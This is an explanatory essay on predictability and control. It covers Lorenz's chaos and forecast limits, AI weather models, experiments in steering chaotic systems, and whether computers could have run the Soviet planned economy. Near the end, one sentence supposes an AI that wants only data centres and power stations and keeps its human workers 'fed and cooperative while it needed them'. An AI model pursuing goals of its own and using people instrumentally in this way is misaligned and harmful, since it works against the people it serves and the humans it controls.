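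The finite limit disappears if the energy of the motions falls off steeply enough towards small sizes. Small eddies then turn over no faster than large ones, and each halving of the starting error adds the same amount of forecast time. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the model behind the estimates is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but stressed results for an energy distribution typical of a different kind of turbulence. More complete models still support the basic mechanism. In physics-based simulations that Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, the smallest starting errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further brought diminishing returns.

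*Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1960s computer model in which errors doubled every five days, although people often credit the 1969 paper. Lorenz reached a similar limit in *Climatic Predictability* (1975). Errors in the small-scale motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they produce errors of about one metre per second in the large-scale winds, even if the large scales were perfectly known at the start. Those errors then double every three days, so twelve days later they would reach 16 metres per second, when the forecast is hardly better than a guess.

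It is less clear whether small motions are what limits forecasts today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that large-scale errors dominated the forecasts they studied, and suggested that these may often spoil a forecast before errors at the smallest scales have time to spread to larger ones. If so, part of the present uncertainty can be reduced, because satellites and weather balloons can measure a storm system much more easily than every gust.

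### A day per decade

The standard way to score a forecast is to compare its departures from the normal weather for the date with the actual departures. A perfect match scores 100 percent, and forecasters usually call a forecast useful if it scores above 60 percent. The forecast horizon is how far ahead forecasts still beat a simple baseline, such as the long-run average. It extends a little past the point where scores drop to 60 percent.

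*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reviewed the first decades of computer forecasting. Forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Over the same period, computing power grew about tenfold every five years, or about a hundredfold for each day gained.

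One reason large increases in computing have improved forecasts only modestly is that finer detail takes much more computation. A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid, and a finer grid needs more points and shorter time steps. Lorenz estimated that doubling the grid spacing could make a model about ten times faster. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in computing allows a grid only about four times finer.

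Part of the improvement came from observations and better methods for using them. By 2015 a forecasting centre took in about 10 million observations a day, and had much better methods for combining them into one estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, caught up with the northern ones around 1999, when forecasters learned to use satellite data properly. Bauer and colleagues say that the contributions of computing, observations and methods are hard to separate, because a better model also makes better use of the observations.

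In February 2014 a six-day forecast for Europe failed badly, and researchers traced a large part of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast and kept conditions in that region close to what actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half. A faster computer could not have reduced the error this way without the missing wind measurements.

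Amodei says that an enormous increase in computing extends a forecast of a chaotic system only slightly. This is true of the weather, but even a few extra days of warning can make it possible to evacuate a coast. In 2012, forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead.

### Forecasts without equations

Until recently, every serious global forecast came from solving the equations of air flow, heat and moisture. The new AI models instead use a neural network trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. Given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, the network predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to any length.

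Many experts thought that forecasting from past data alone was hopeless. One estimate, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall, was that it would take 10<sup>30</sup> years of data. This assumed the forecaster would find a past day almost identical to today and predict the weather that followed it. Neural networks don't need such a match, because they learn general rules for how weather develops and can apply what they learn in one region to another. The estimate was correct for one method, but people took it as a limit on all methods. Anyone who calls some uncertainty irreducible risks making the same mistake.

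AI forecasts are now routine. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which also runs one of the best physics-based models, began operating an AI model in February 2025. In July 2025 it added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF says the ensemble is more than 10 times faster than its physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI models, once trained, are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

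The gains in accuracy are smaller. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports improvements of up to 25 percent over the physics-based ensemble, but worse results higher in the atmosphere. If errors double every three days, a 25 percent smaller error adds about a day and a quarter of lead time. So at its best the AI ensemble gained about as much as an earlier decade of research, while using a tiny fraction of the energy. The second version, which went live in May 2026, added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover that ECMWF found more accurate than those of the physics-based model.

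AI models do less well with extremes. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain and snow on the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both of ECMWF's ensembles underestimated the peak. The AI ensemble seems to have underestimated it by more, probably in part because its grid spacing is about 30 kilometres, compared with about 9 for the physics-based ensemble. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite other research in which physics-based models outperformed AI on record-breaking events, which have few or no examples in the training data.

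These systems still depend on physics, since the AI ensemble starts from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based model helps to produce. That may change. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that forecasts directly from observations. On 4 December, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. At that range forecasters can only hope to predict average conditions, such as a warmer week than usual, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls weeks three and four very challenging even for averages.

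### Why good AI forecasts miss the butterfly effect

AI models forecast well, but they may not be reliable for finding out how far ahead the weather is predictable. In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig started the AI model Pangu-Weather from almost identical states and measured how fast the forecasts separated. Very small differences grow extremely fast at first in a physics-based model, but in Pangu-Weather they grew at the same slow rate however small they were.

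Chen and colleagues tested four newer models designed to produce ensembles, and concluded that they also have trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence is weaker for three of them, because their small-scale differences began near their maximum and had little room to grow. Only NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a physics-based core, began with much smaller differences, and these did not grow as they should.

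Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect for the same reason that they forecast well. Their training data leave out small, fast motions, so the networks learn the average influence of these motions on larger ones but don't learn to amplify small-scale errors. The researchers tested this by training 12 networks of identical design on data from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying how complete the data were. The networks trained on the complete data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals.

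Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days, though its errors grew more realistically. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the toy atmosphere, because the one-hour version reuses its own output 24 times as often, and the network's own mistakes may account for some of the loss.

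This is encouraging for a planner, because a good forecast doesn't require a perfect simulation. Someone who wants to know where a storm will be next Thursday can do better by ignoring the gusts than by simulating them all. But we can't use a model that leaves out the fastest-growing errors to estimate how soon those errors would spoil a forecast of the real atmosphere.

### How far away is the limit?

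*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports a widely cited estimate by Zhang and colleagues (2019), who used physics-based models. They found that a tenfold reduction in the starting error of current forecasts would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Today's useful range is nine or ten days. If errors doubled every three days from the start, the same reduction would add ten days. The smaller gain of five or six days is consistent with Lorenz's argument that smaller errors grow faster.

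Vonich and Hakim obtained much longer forecasts. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and searched for the starting conditions that made its forecasts most accurate. For each start date, they took the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state, ran the forecast, and compared every six-hour step with the weather that followed. They then calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, made a small change, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times, gradually lengthening the forecast, and ended with a starting state whose forecast fitted the weather over the whole period.

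They did this for 732 start times in 2020 and reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of forecasts, fitted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33. The procedure always worked. The starting state contains only 1.6 percent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce, so it can't simply have stored that weather.

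But they had to know the following weeks of weather to find the right starting state. In the same way, someone who has watched a pinball bounce twelve times can work out where it started almost to the width of an atom, because only a minute range of starting points leads to that path. The growth of errors that ruins prediction makes this kind of hindsight more precise, but that precision doesn't help anyone predict the path of the next ball.

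Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in its error was 21 percent, four days into the forecast. This version of GraphCast also uses grid cells about 100 kilometres wide, which leave out the small motions on which Lorenz's argument depends. The result shows that suitable starting states exist for a model of large-scale weather, but Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast. But the average correction had a regular pattern, mostly a stronger circulation of air in the tropics, and forecasters could learn a recurring error like this from past years and correct it in advance.

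The various estimates use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Basis of the estimate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 1960s model with errors doubling every five days | about 2 weeks |
| Tenfold smaller starting error than today | about 15 days |
| Simulations detailed enough to include storm clouds | 17 days in middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Average of an ensemble of forecasts | about 23 days |
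| Starting state fitted to the known outcome | 27.5 days useful, 33 detectable |

A superintelligence with far better instruments might therefore double today's useful range, which would help farmers, airlines and armies. None of these estimates suggests that it could predict in March whether rain will fall on a particular day in June.

### Pushing the weather

Von Neumann hoped to control the unstable processes, and the methods for controlling chaos with small pushes show that this was not absurd. Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried it on Lorenz's 1963 model. The state of this model traces a shape with two wings and switches between them at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it in one wing. They treated one run of the model as the real weather, which the controller could observe only through noisy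 measurements, and repeated four steps:

1. Combine the latest measurement with the previous forecast to estimate the current state.
2. Run an ensemble of forecasts from slightly different versions of that estimate.
3. If any forecast crosses to the other wing, compare it with one that does not. The difference between them shows in which direction to push.
4. Apply a small push in that direction to the "real" run.

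The method kept the system in the chosen wing. In 2023 Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used a similar method to make extreme events rarer in a model with 40 variables arranged in a circle, like weather stations along a line of latitude. How well it worked depended on the quality of the observations, the length of the forecasts, and the size and location of the pushes. The forecasts only had to be long enough to give warning of the unwanted event.

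These experiments assume that a controller can make the changes it chooses. A researcher can change any variable in a simulation by an exact amount, but nobody has a device that can make a small, precise change to the wind across a whole region. Without one, a controller could not steer the real weather this way.

Attempts at weather modification have had modest results. Cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles of silver iodide to make ice form, works only where suitable clouds already exist. In *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding* (2020), Katja Friedrich and colleagues used radar to measure the snow from three seeding flights over Idaho in 2017. The total was about 700,000 cubic metres of water, or some 280 Olympic swimming pools, which is useful to a local reservoir but far too small an effect to reverse a polar winter.

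The United States also tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them in Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1983. Winds dropped after seeding on several occasions, but researchers later saw the same changes in unseeded hurricanes and could no longer attribute the drops to seeding. A controller who can't predict what a storm would have done by itself has trouble learning whether an intervention worked. Repeated trials can solve this problem, but large hurricanes are rare and differ from one another.

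### Does an inexact model rule out control?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that machines will never match human intelligence, and so will never rule. They reason that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does.

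The atmosphere is a good test of whether complexity makes a system impossible to predict. Energy constantly flows through it, its parts interact at every scale, and no exact model of it exists. Yet inexact models predict it well for more than a week, and the AI models do so without anyone writing down the equations. How accurate a model needs to be depends on its purpose, and one that can't locate next month's storms may still be good enough for ordering an evacuation on Monday.

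Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case if they mean that some predictions will always be out of reach, since the weather does appear to have a limit of this kind. But human rulers have governed without adequate models of either the weather or their subjects. A more serious reason to doubt that the success of weather models would carry over to society is that people, unlike air, may change their behavior when they hear a forecast.

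### Why the average is easier than the day

Nobody can predict the temperature in Chicago on 14 July next year, but we can safely predict that July will be warmer than January. Two runs of Lorenz's 1963 model that start almost alike soon switch between the model's two wings at different times. Yet both trace the same two-winged shape, and in the long run the share of time spent in each wing is about the same for both. Growing errors make the order of states unpredictable, but they don't change which states are possible or the long-run averages, so the averages can still be predicted.

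Lorenz discussed two questions about such averages. The first is whether the next winter, or the next century, will be colder than the last. This is still a forecast of a particular period, and it depends on slow parts of the system such as the sea surface temperature, which changes much more slowly than the air temperature. The second is how the climate would differ if the atmosphere contained twice as much carbon dioxide. Answering this requires knowing how the gas alters the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates, but not which days it will rain.

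However, averages are not always easy to predict. Lorenz pointed out that a system may have two or more possible climates, each of which would last indefinitely, and chance may decide which one it falls into. Other systems stay in one climate for a long time and then switch, as the Earth perhaps does between ice ages and warm periods. In such cases, the average of the past century may differ greatly from that of the next.

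A planner can also change averages without predicting any particular day, because a sustained change in the Earth's energy balance shifts the whole range of weather. People have already done this by accident. In 1955, when no computer could forecast the weather a week ahead, von Neumann noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. To produce a chosen climate, a planner would have to know how strongly the averages respond to each intervention, and keep intervening for decades. The planner would also have to deal with people who preferred a different climate, since, as von Neumann saw, a change made over one region can affect the weather a quarter of the way around the globe.

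## The Soviet planned economy: could a faster computer have run it?

From 1928 until its last years, the Soviet Union ran most of its economy by plan. The state owned the factories, and officials in Moscow decided what they made and who received it. The country industrialised quickly and built nuclear weapons and space rockets, but its shops often lacked ordinary goods such as shoes. Economists and mathematicians disagreed about why planning was hard. If the main obstacle was the amount of arithmetic, faster computers could remove it, and a superintelligence might run a whole economy from one place. But planning may also have gone badly for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic.

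### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument before the first Soviet five-year plan. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he asked how a socialist state would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour. A private company adds up these costs in money and compares them with the savings. Mises held that goods such as iron and machinery have meaningful prices only when separate owners buy and sell them. A state that owned all of these goods would have no common unit for comparing a tonne of iron with a week's work, so it would have to rely on vague estimates. He accepted that people could still use money for consumer goods, and that planning might work in an economy where nothing ever changed.

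The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 with a scheme called market socialism. As Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes it, the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set prices. The board would find the right prices by trial and error. Suppose it sets the price of coal at 10 roubles, and factories ask for 120 tonnes while the mines offer only 100. The board raises the price to 11 roubles, and demand falls to 114 tonnes while supply rises to 104. At 12 roubles both are 108, and the board stops. The board is using feedback, as a thermostat does, so it does not need to forecast demand for coal.

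Lange was answering Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who had argued that planners could not in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that determine prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) then made the different argument that nobody has all the relevant information. Anyone who did could find the best plan by pure logic. The information is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as a machine that is idle this week, a ship about to sail half empty or a warehouse with spare stock. Officials cannot collect this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter for the decision. Circumstances also change daily, so somebody on the spot has to decide.

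That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn it from a few prices. Suppose a source of tin disappears. The price of tin rises, and people use less of it, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the people who already used those substitutes adjust too.

Lange lived to see electronic computers and thought they had settled the matter. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He compared the market to an old-fashioned computing device that works slowly, overshoots, and makes some people richer and others poorer while it searches for the answer. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and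 that planners would have to check their forecasts for consumer goods against what people actually bought.

This answers Hayek and Robbins's arguments from the 1930s well, but it hardly addresses Hayek's 1945 argument, because a computer can solve the equations only after somebody has put the right numbers into them.

### How Soviet planners made a plan

In practice, Soviet planners did not use Lange's method of adjusting prices. The State Planning Committee, Gosplan, drew up a "material balance" for each important product, with its sources on one side (production, stocks and imports) and its uses on the other (factories, households, exports and reserves). The yearly routine went roughly as follows:

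1. Gosplan sent provisional output targets to the ministries, which divided them among their factories.
2. Each factory worked out what materials it would need and sent its requests back up.
3. Gosplan added up the requests for each product and compared them with the planned supply.
4. Where the requests were too large, Gosplan raised the producers' target, cut somebody's allocation or arranged imports.

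The fourth step is difficult because correcting one balance upsets others. Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, mining a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel for rails and machines, and the plan is 100 tonnes of steel short. Making another 100 tonnes of steel takes another 100 tonnes of coal, which takes 10 tonnes of steel, which takes 10 tonnes of coal, and so on. The mills have to make about 111 extra tonnes of steel. If planners stop after adding the first 100 tonnes of steel and of coal, the plan is still 10 tonnes short of steel.

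Two products need only three or four rounds, but Gosplan kept balances for about 2,000 groups of products. For decades it worked them out largely by hand, so it seldom had time for more than a round or two. It covered the remaining gaps by cutting supplies to low-priority users, often makers of consumer goods, or by telling factories to manage with less. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), a review of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty* about Soviet planners, describes good factories that stood idle because they lacked a single part.

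### Kantorovich's method

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had found a better method in 1939, called linear programming, which works out the plan that gets the most out of limited resources. He came up with it while working on a planning problem for the plywood industry, according to C4SS's *Mathematical Optimization and the Economic Calculation Problem*.

Suppose a textile mill has 100 kilograms of cotton and 110 hours of labour. A sheet takes 2 kilograms of cotton and 1 hour. A shirt takes 1 kilogram and 2 hours. The planner values a sheet at 5 points and a shirt at 4. If the mill makes x sheets and y shirts, the planner has to make 5x + 4y as large as possible while keeping 2x + y at or below 100 and x + 2y at or below 110. On a graph, these limits are straight lines that enclose an area of possible plans. At least one best plan always lies at a corner of this area. Apart from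 making nothing, the corners are:

| Sheets | Shirts | Cotton used (kg) | Labour used (hours) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| 0 | 55 | 55 | 110 | 220 |
| 30 | 40 | 100 | 110 | 310 |

The best plan is 30 sheets and 40 shirts. With thousands of products there are too many corners to list, but in 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig developed the simplex method, which moves from one corner to a better neighbouring one until no neighbouring corner is better.

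The solution also contains prices, which economists call shadow prices. One more kilogram of cotton would let the mill earn 2 more points, and one more hour of labour 1 more. These prices let a planner compare cotton with labour in a common unit, which Mises had said was impossible without private owners. So he seems to have been wrong that a socialist state could not calculate rationally even in principle. But the shadow prices are correct only if the planner knows how much cotton and labour there is, how much of each goes into a sheet and a shirt, and what sheets and shirts are worth.

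Soviet economists did use the method in single industries. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, Said (2016) credits them with some success in steel, where about 60,000 customers ordered 10,000 types of product. Said also quotes a researcher who complained of spending 90 percent of his time cleaning the data and 10 percent modelling.

### The network that nobody paid for

From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, made a much more ambitious proposal for a computer network covering the whole Soviet economy. It was later known by its Russian initials as OGAS. A centre in Moscow would connect to about 200 regional centres and, through them, to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would get their figures much sooner, and Glushkov hoped that electronic accounts would eventually replace cash.

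The government never paid for the full network. The Politburo considered it in October 1970 but approved only a much reduced version after the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. Ministries then built their own computer centres, most of which could not exchange data with one another. Benjamin Peters, who describes these events in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames much of this on rivalry between government bodies. The Finance Ministry and the Central Statistical Administration, for instance, each feared that the other would gain control of the network, and more computing power would not have ended that rivalry.

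Kantorovich's allies had a less centralised plan, which was to calculate only the prices and let factories buy and sell at them. In *Red Plenty*, they are delighted by a paper calculating that Glushkov's scheme, with 50 million variables and 5 million constraints, would take the best machine available about a hundred million years. Soviet computers of the 1960s performed at most about a million operations a second. If the novel's figure were right, one of today's exascale supercomputers, which perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, would finish in under an hour.

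### How long would the calculation take?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a more careful estimate in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). It starts from a count by the economist Alec Nove, who reported that the Soviet economy of 1983 had 12 million identifiably different products, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. For the fastest methods that Shalizi knew of, the number of arithmetic steps that guarantees a solution is proportional to

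(m + n)<sup>3/2</sup> × n<sup>2</sup> × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. If we ignore m and ε, the work grows as n<sup>3.5</sup>. For 12 million products, that is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would take an exascale machine about 70 days. With as many constraints as products and an error of one part in a million, the time grows 39-fold, to more than seven years.

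The plan also has to set many more than 12 million quantities. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan has to count coats in the two cities as different products. Shalizi assumes 1,000 locations, which he considers very conservative. That makes 12 billion quantities and multiplies the work by 1,000<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 30 billion. Goods that spoil, or that people need at a particular time, would add still more quantities.

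However, the formula describes the hardest problem of a given size, and real ones are usually much easier. Shalizi says that in 2012 good commercial software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. At 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second, the desktop would have needed about two million years for the 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations given by the formula. One reason for the gap is that making a product usually requires few others directly. A shoe factory uses leather and glue but almost none of the other 12 million products, so most of the numbers in the problem are zeros, which good software skips.

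Shalizi's best-known figure is that a single plan for 12 billion quantities would take a thousand years. To get it, he supposes that a desktop could solve the smaller problem in one second and multiplies by 30 billion. He therefore takes the starting time from experience (and improves on it), but takes the rate of growth from the worst case. The answer for an exascale machine depends enormously on this choice:

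| Assumption | 12 million quantities | 12 billion quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case formula, n<sup>3.5</sup> | 70 days | 6 billion years |
| Five minutes on a desktop, then growth as n<sup>3.5</sup> | a fraction of a second | 11 days |

The second row is too optimistic in assuming that a supercomputer can divide the work perfectly among its processors. But it is too pessimistic if the calculation for real problems grows more slowly than the formula implies. Better algorithms have helped at least as much as faster machines. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, and that most of the gain came from better algorithms. The length of the calculation is therefore a weak argument against central planning.

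Planners could also simplify the problem. Crooked Timber's *Red Plenty Coda* (2012), a reply to Shalizi, suggests planning in two stages. The planner first divides resources among 1,000 industries, treating the output of each as one product, and then plans 1,000 products within each industry. By the n<sup>3.5</sup> rule, solving for a million products at once takes about 10<sup>21</sup> steps, while the two-stage method takes about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 30 million times fewer. The two-stage method is less accurate because the first stage ignores differences between products within an industry. Kantorovich criticised other economists' tables for lumping products together in this way.

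Shalizi reports that, as far as anyone knows, finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan, so calculating only the prices, as Kantorovich's allies hoped to do, would not save any work. Ordinary trading may be quicker. In a model by Robert Axtell, people who trade in pairs come close to equilibrium prices in a number of steps that grows only as n<sup>2</sup>. The result depends on who happens to trade with whom first, so it may be far from the one a planner would have chosen.

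### What straight lines leave out

Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth shirt takes exactly as much cotton and labour as the first. Many kinds of production are not like this. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it carries one passenger, and a steel mill costs a great deal before it makes any steel.

Suppose the mill's shirt machines take 30 hours to set up. The best plan with shirts is now 40 sheets and 20 shirts, worth 280 points, and the best plan without them is still 50 sheets, worth 250. The planner has to solve the problem twice, once with the machines running and once without, and compare the answers. Ten production lines that need setting up can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, and 400 lines in about 10<sup>120</sup>. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. Shalizi points out that set-up costs also undermine the standard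 proofs that markets are efficient, so this difficulty is not an argument for markets.

### More plans than anyone could check

The most sweeping argument against planning by computer is Heylighen's, that no computer could search every option. If each of the 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion billion plans a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about one in 60,000 of the 10<sup>120</sup> combinations. The argument goes back to the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who made it in 1972 about goals that involve many interacting variables. Heylighen's example is a machine that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. If it replaces wooden parts with metal because of termites, it has to prevent rust. If it replaces the metal with concrete, it has to prevent concrete rot.

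Gwern answered arguments of this type in *Complexity No Bar to AI*. A planner does not need the perfect answer, and good approximations often take little computation. Existing programs find routes through millions of cities that are probably within 2 or 3 percent of the shortest, although nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest one. A planner can sometimes tell how good an approximation is without knowing the best answer. In the textile mill, the best plan would score 310 points if set-up took no time, so no real plan can score higher. A planner who has found the plan worth 280 therefore knows that it achieves at least 90 percent of what is possible.

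The number of options is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Kantorovich's method finds the best of infinitely many combinations of sheets and shirts after checking only a handful. The number becomes an obstacle only when the problem has no structure that lets a planner rule out most of the options at once.

Gwern's point does not help with every calculation. Shalizi notes that accepting a rougher answer barely speeds up the standard methods for linear programming. By his formula, tolerating an error of 1 percent instead of one part in a million makes the calculation only three times faster. The large speedups come from changing the method, as in the two-stage plan.

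Ashby's own account of goals also weakens the argument. As Heylighen reports it, achieving a goal usually means keeping many variables within acceptable limits rather than finding a single best state. A controller can often do that by feedback, correcting each variable as it drifts, without listing the possible futures. For example, the paperclip maker could wait until it saw termites before acting against them.

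### What a faster computer would not know

Even an instant calculation needs correct data. Some of the local knowledge in Hayek's examples has become easy to collect since 1945. Ships transmit their positions, tills record every sale, and a warehouse can count its stock automatically. But a shift supervisor may know that one machine jams in damp weather, or that two workers do better apart, without having written it down. People also have knowledge they can use but not fully explain, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this knowledge "tacit".

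People also had reasons to mislead the planners. Suppose a factory that could make 120 tonnes tells its ministry it can make 100. The ministry sets a target of 105, and the factory makes 106 and collects its bonus. A computer using the factory's figure would calculate the best plan for a less productive economy than the real one. Factories also chose the easiest way to meet the target. As Slate Star Codex puts it, a manager judged by the number of products was better off making ten million defective ones than 9,999,999 excellent ones.

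Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with lies. Better measurement would catch some of them. A planner with electricity meters and delivery records, for example, could tell when a factory had misreported its output. Spare capacity is harder to detect because it shows only when people work as hard as they can. If the planner raises the target whenever they do, they learn to hold back.

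The planner also has to decide how much each product is worth. If the value of a shirt drops from 4 points to 2, the best plan for the textile mill changes from 30 sheets and 40 shirts to 50 sheets and no shirts, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases. Somebody has to set such values for millions of products, and Shalizi argues that neither a dictator nor a parliament could have a considered opinion about them all. Kantorovich avoided setting values by asking planners to fix the proportions in advance, such as three shirts for every two sheets, but they still have to choose those proportions.

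This problem is much smaller for a planner who wants only a few things. If the aim is to make as many tanks as possible, the planner needs to set a value only for tanks, and linear programming can calculate the values of steel, coal and machine tools. The Soviet Union was better at making weapons than shoes, which fits this pattern. An AI that wanted only data centres and power stations would not have to know what colour of sheets people prefer, although it would still have to keep its human workers fed and cooperative while it needed them. A government can also keep control without running an efficient economy, as the Communist Party did for about 70 years.

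A plan based on existing products and methods also leaves out those not yet invented. Lange observed that the television industry created the demand for television sets. He used this to argue that governments should plan investment, since market prices reflect only present conditions. But a planner in 1920 could not have calculated the value of television from existing data either. Planners can fund research without knowing what it will produce, as Soviet planners did, but they are then betting on inventors much as investors do.

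### Does AI answer Hayek?

The collapse of the Soviet Union discredited central planning for a generation, but according to *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, a recent history, the hope of achieving socialism's aims survived. Advances in AI have revived the debate. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning because it can turn tacit local knowledge into data that a headquarters can use, and can process far more of that data than any group of managers.

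Their model describes a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. It asks who should own the cafés, given that people put more effort into improving something when they can keep part of the gain. If the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, the model agrees with Hayek, and the managers should own the cafés. The answer can change if AI makes the knowledge transferable. It then depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more an extra bit of effort yields when headquarters runs all the cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of the yield from working with headquarters that a manager could obtain alone. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if

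λ > 1 + 3α

For example, if managers can obtain a fifth of the yield on their own, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

A headquarters may be able to keep track of only K cafés out of N. The condition then becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If there are 100 cafés, α is still a fifth and headquarters can follow only 25 cafés, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better only when coordination multiplies the yield by more than 4.8. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a multiplier of 1.2 is enough.

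Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields installed a system that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' market share grew from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. However, most of this happened before modern AI, and large chains have other advantages, such as bargaining power with suppliers.

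In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well have the opposite effect. Headquarters also have tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow in this direction, but think central control will still prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also doubts that their model supports conclusions about Hayek, socialism and command economies.

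That doubt seems right. In the model, success is a single quantity, the surplus that the parties divide among themselves. A café chain can measure that surplus in money because its customers, landlords and coffee merchants all pay or charge prices. A planner for a whole society has to find another way to value things.

Other economists defend Hayek more directly. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued in 2020 that the main objection to planning was always that information is dispersed, and that without markets people lack the incentive to reveal it or to create new information by starting businesses and inventing things. He considered the difficulty of the optimisation a lesser objection. Much of the data that AI systems learn from supports this view. For example, records of what people bought and at what price exist because shops offered the goods and customers could refuse them. A planner who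 kept the shops, as Lange proposed, would still have those records, but would lose the equivalent information about machines and materials if no separate firms were bidding for them.

Advocates of computerised planning have often left these questions aside. The Scottish computer scientist Paul Cockshott has argued for decades that computers make socialist planning practical. His *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* takes the planners' list of desired outputs as given and assumes that the authorities have effective control over all means of production. Under those assumptions, planning is mostly a computing problem.

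AI may make more difference to tacit knowledge. The economist Eduard Talamàs argues in *Transformative AI and Firms* (2026) that AI frees machines from the "codifiability constraint", so they can now do work whose rules nobody can write down. A system can learn from thousands of examples to judge dough, much as a baker does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage for a while in rare situations, where there are few examples to learn from, but expect it to shrink as AI improves.

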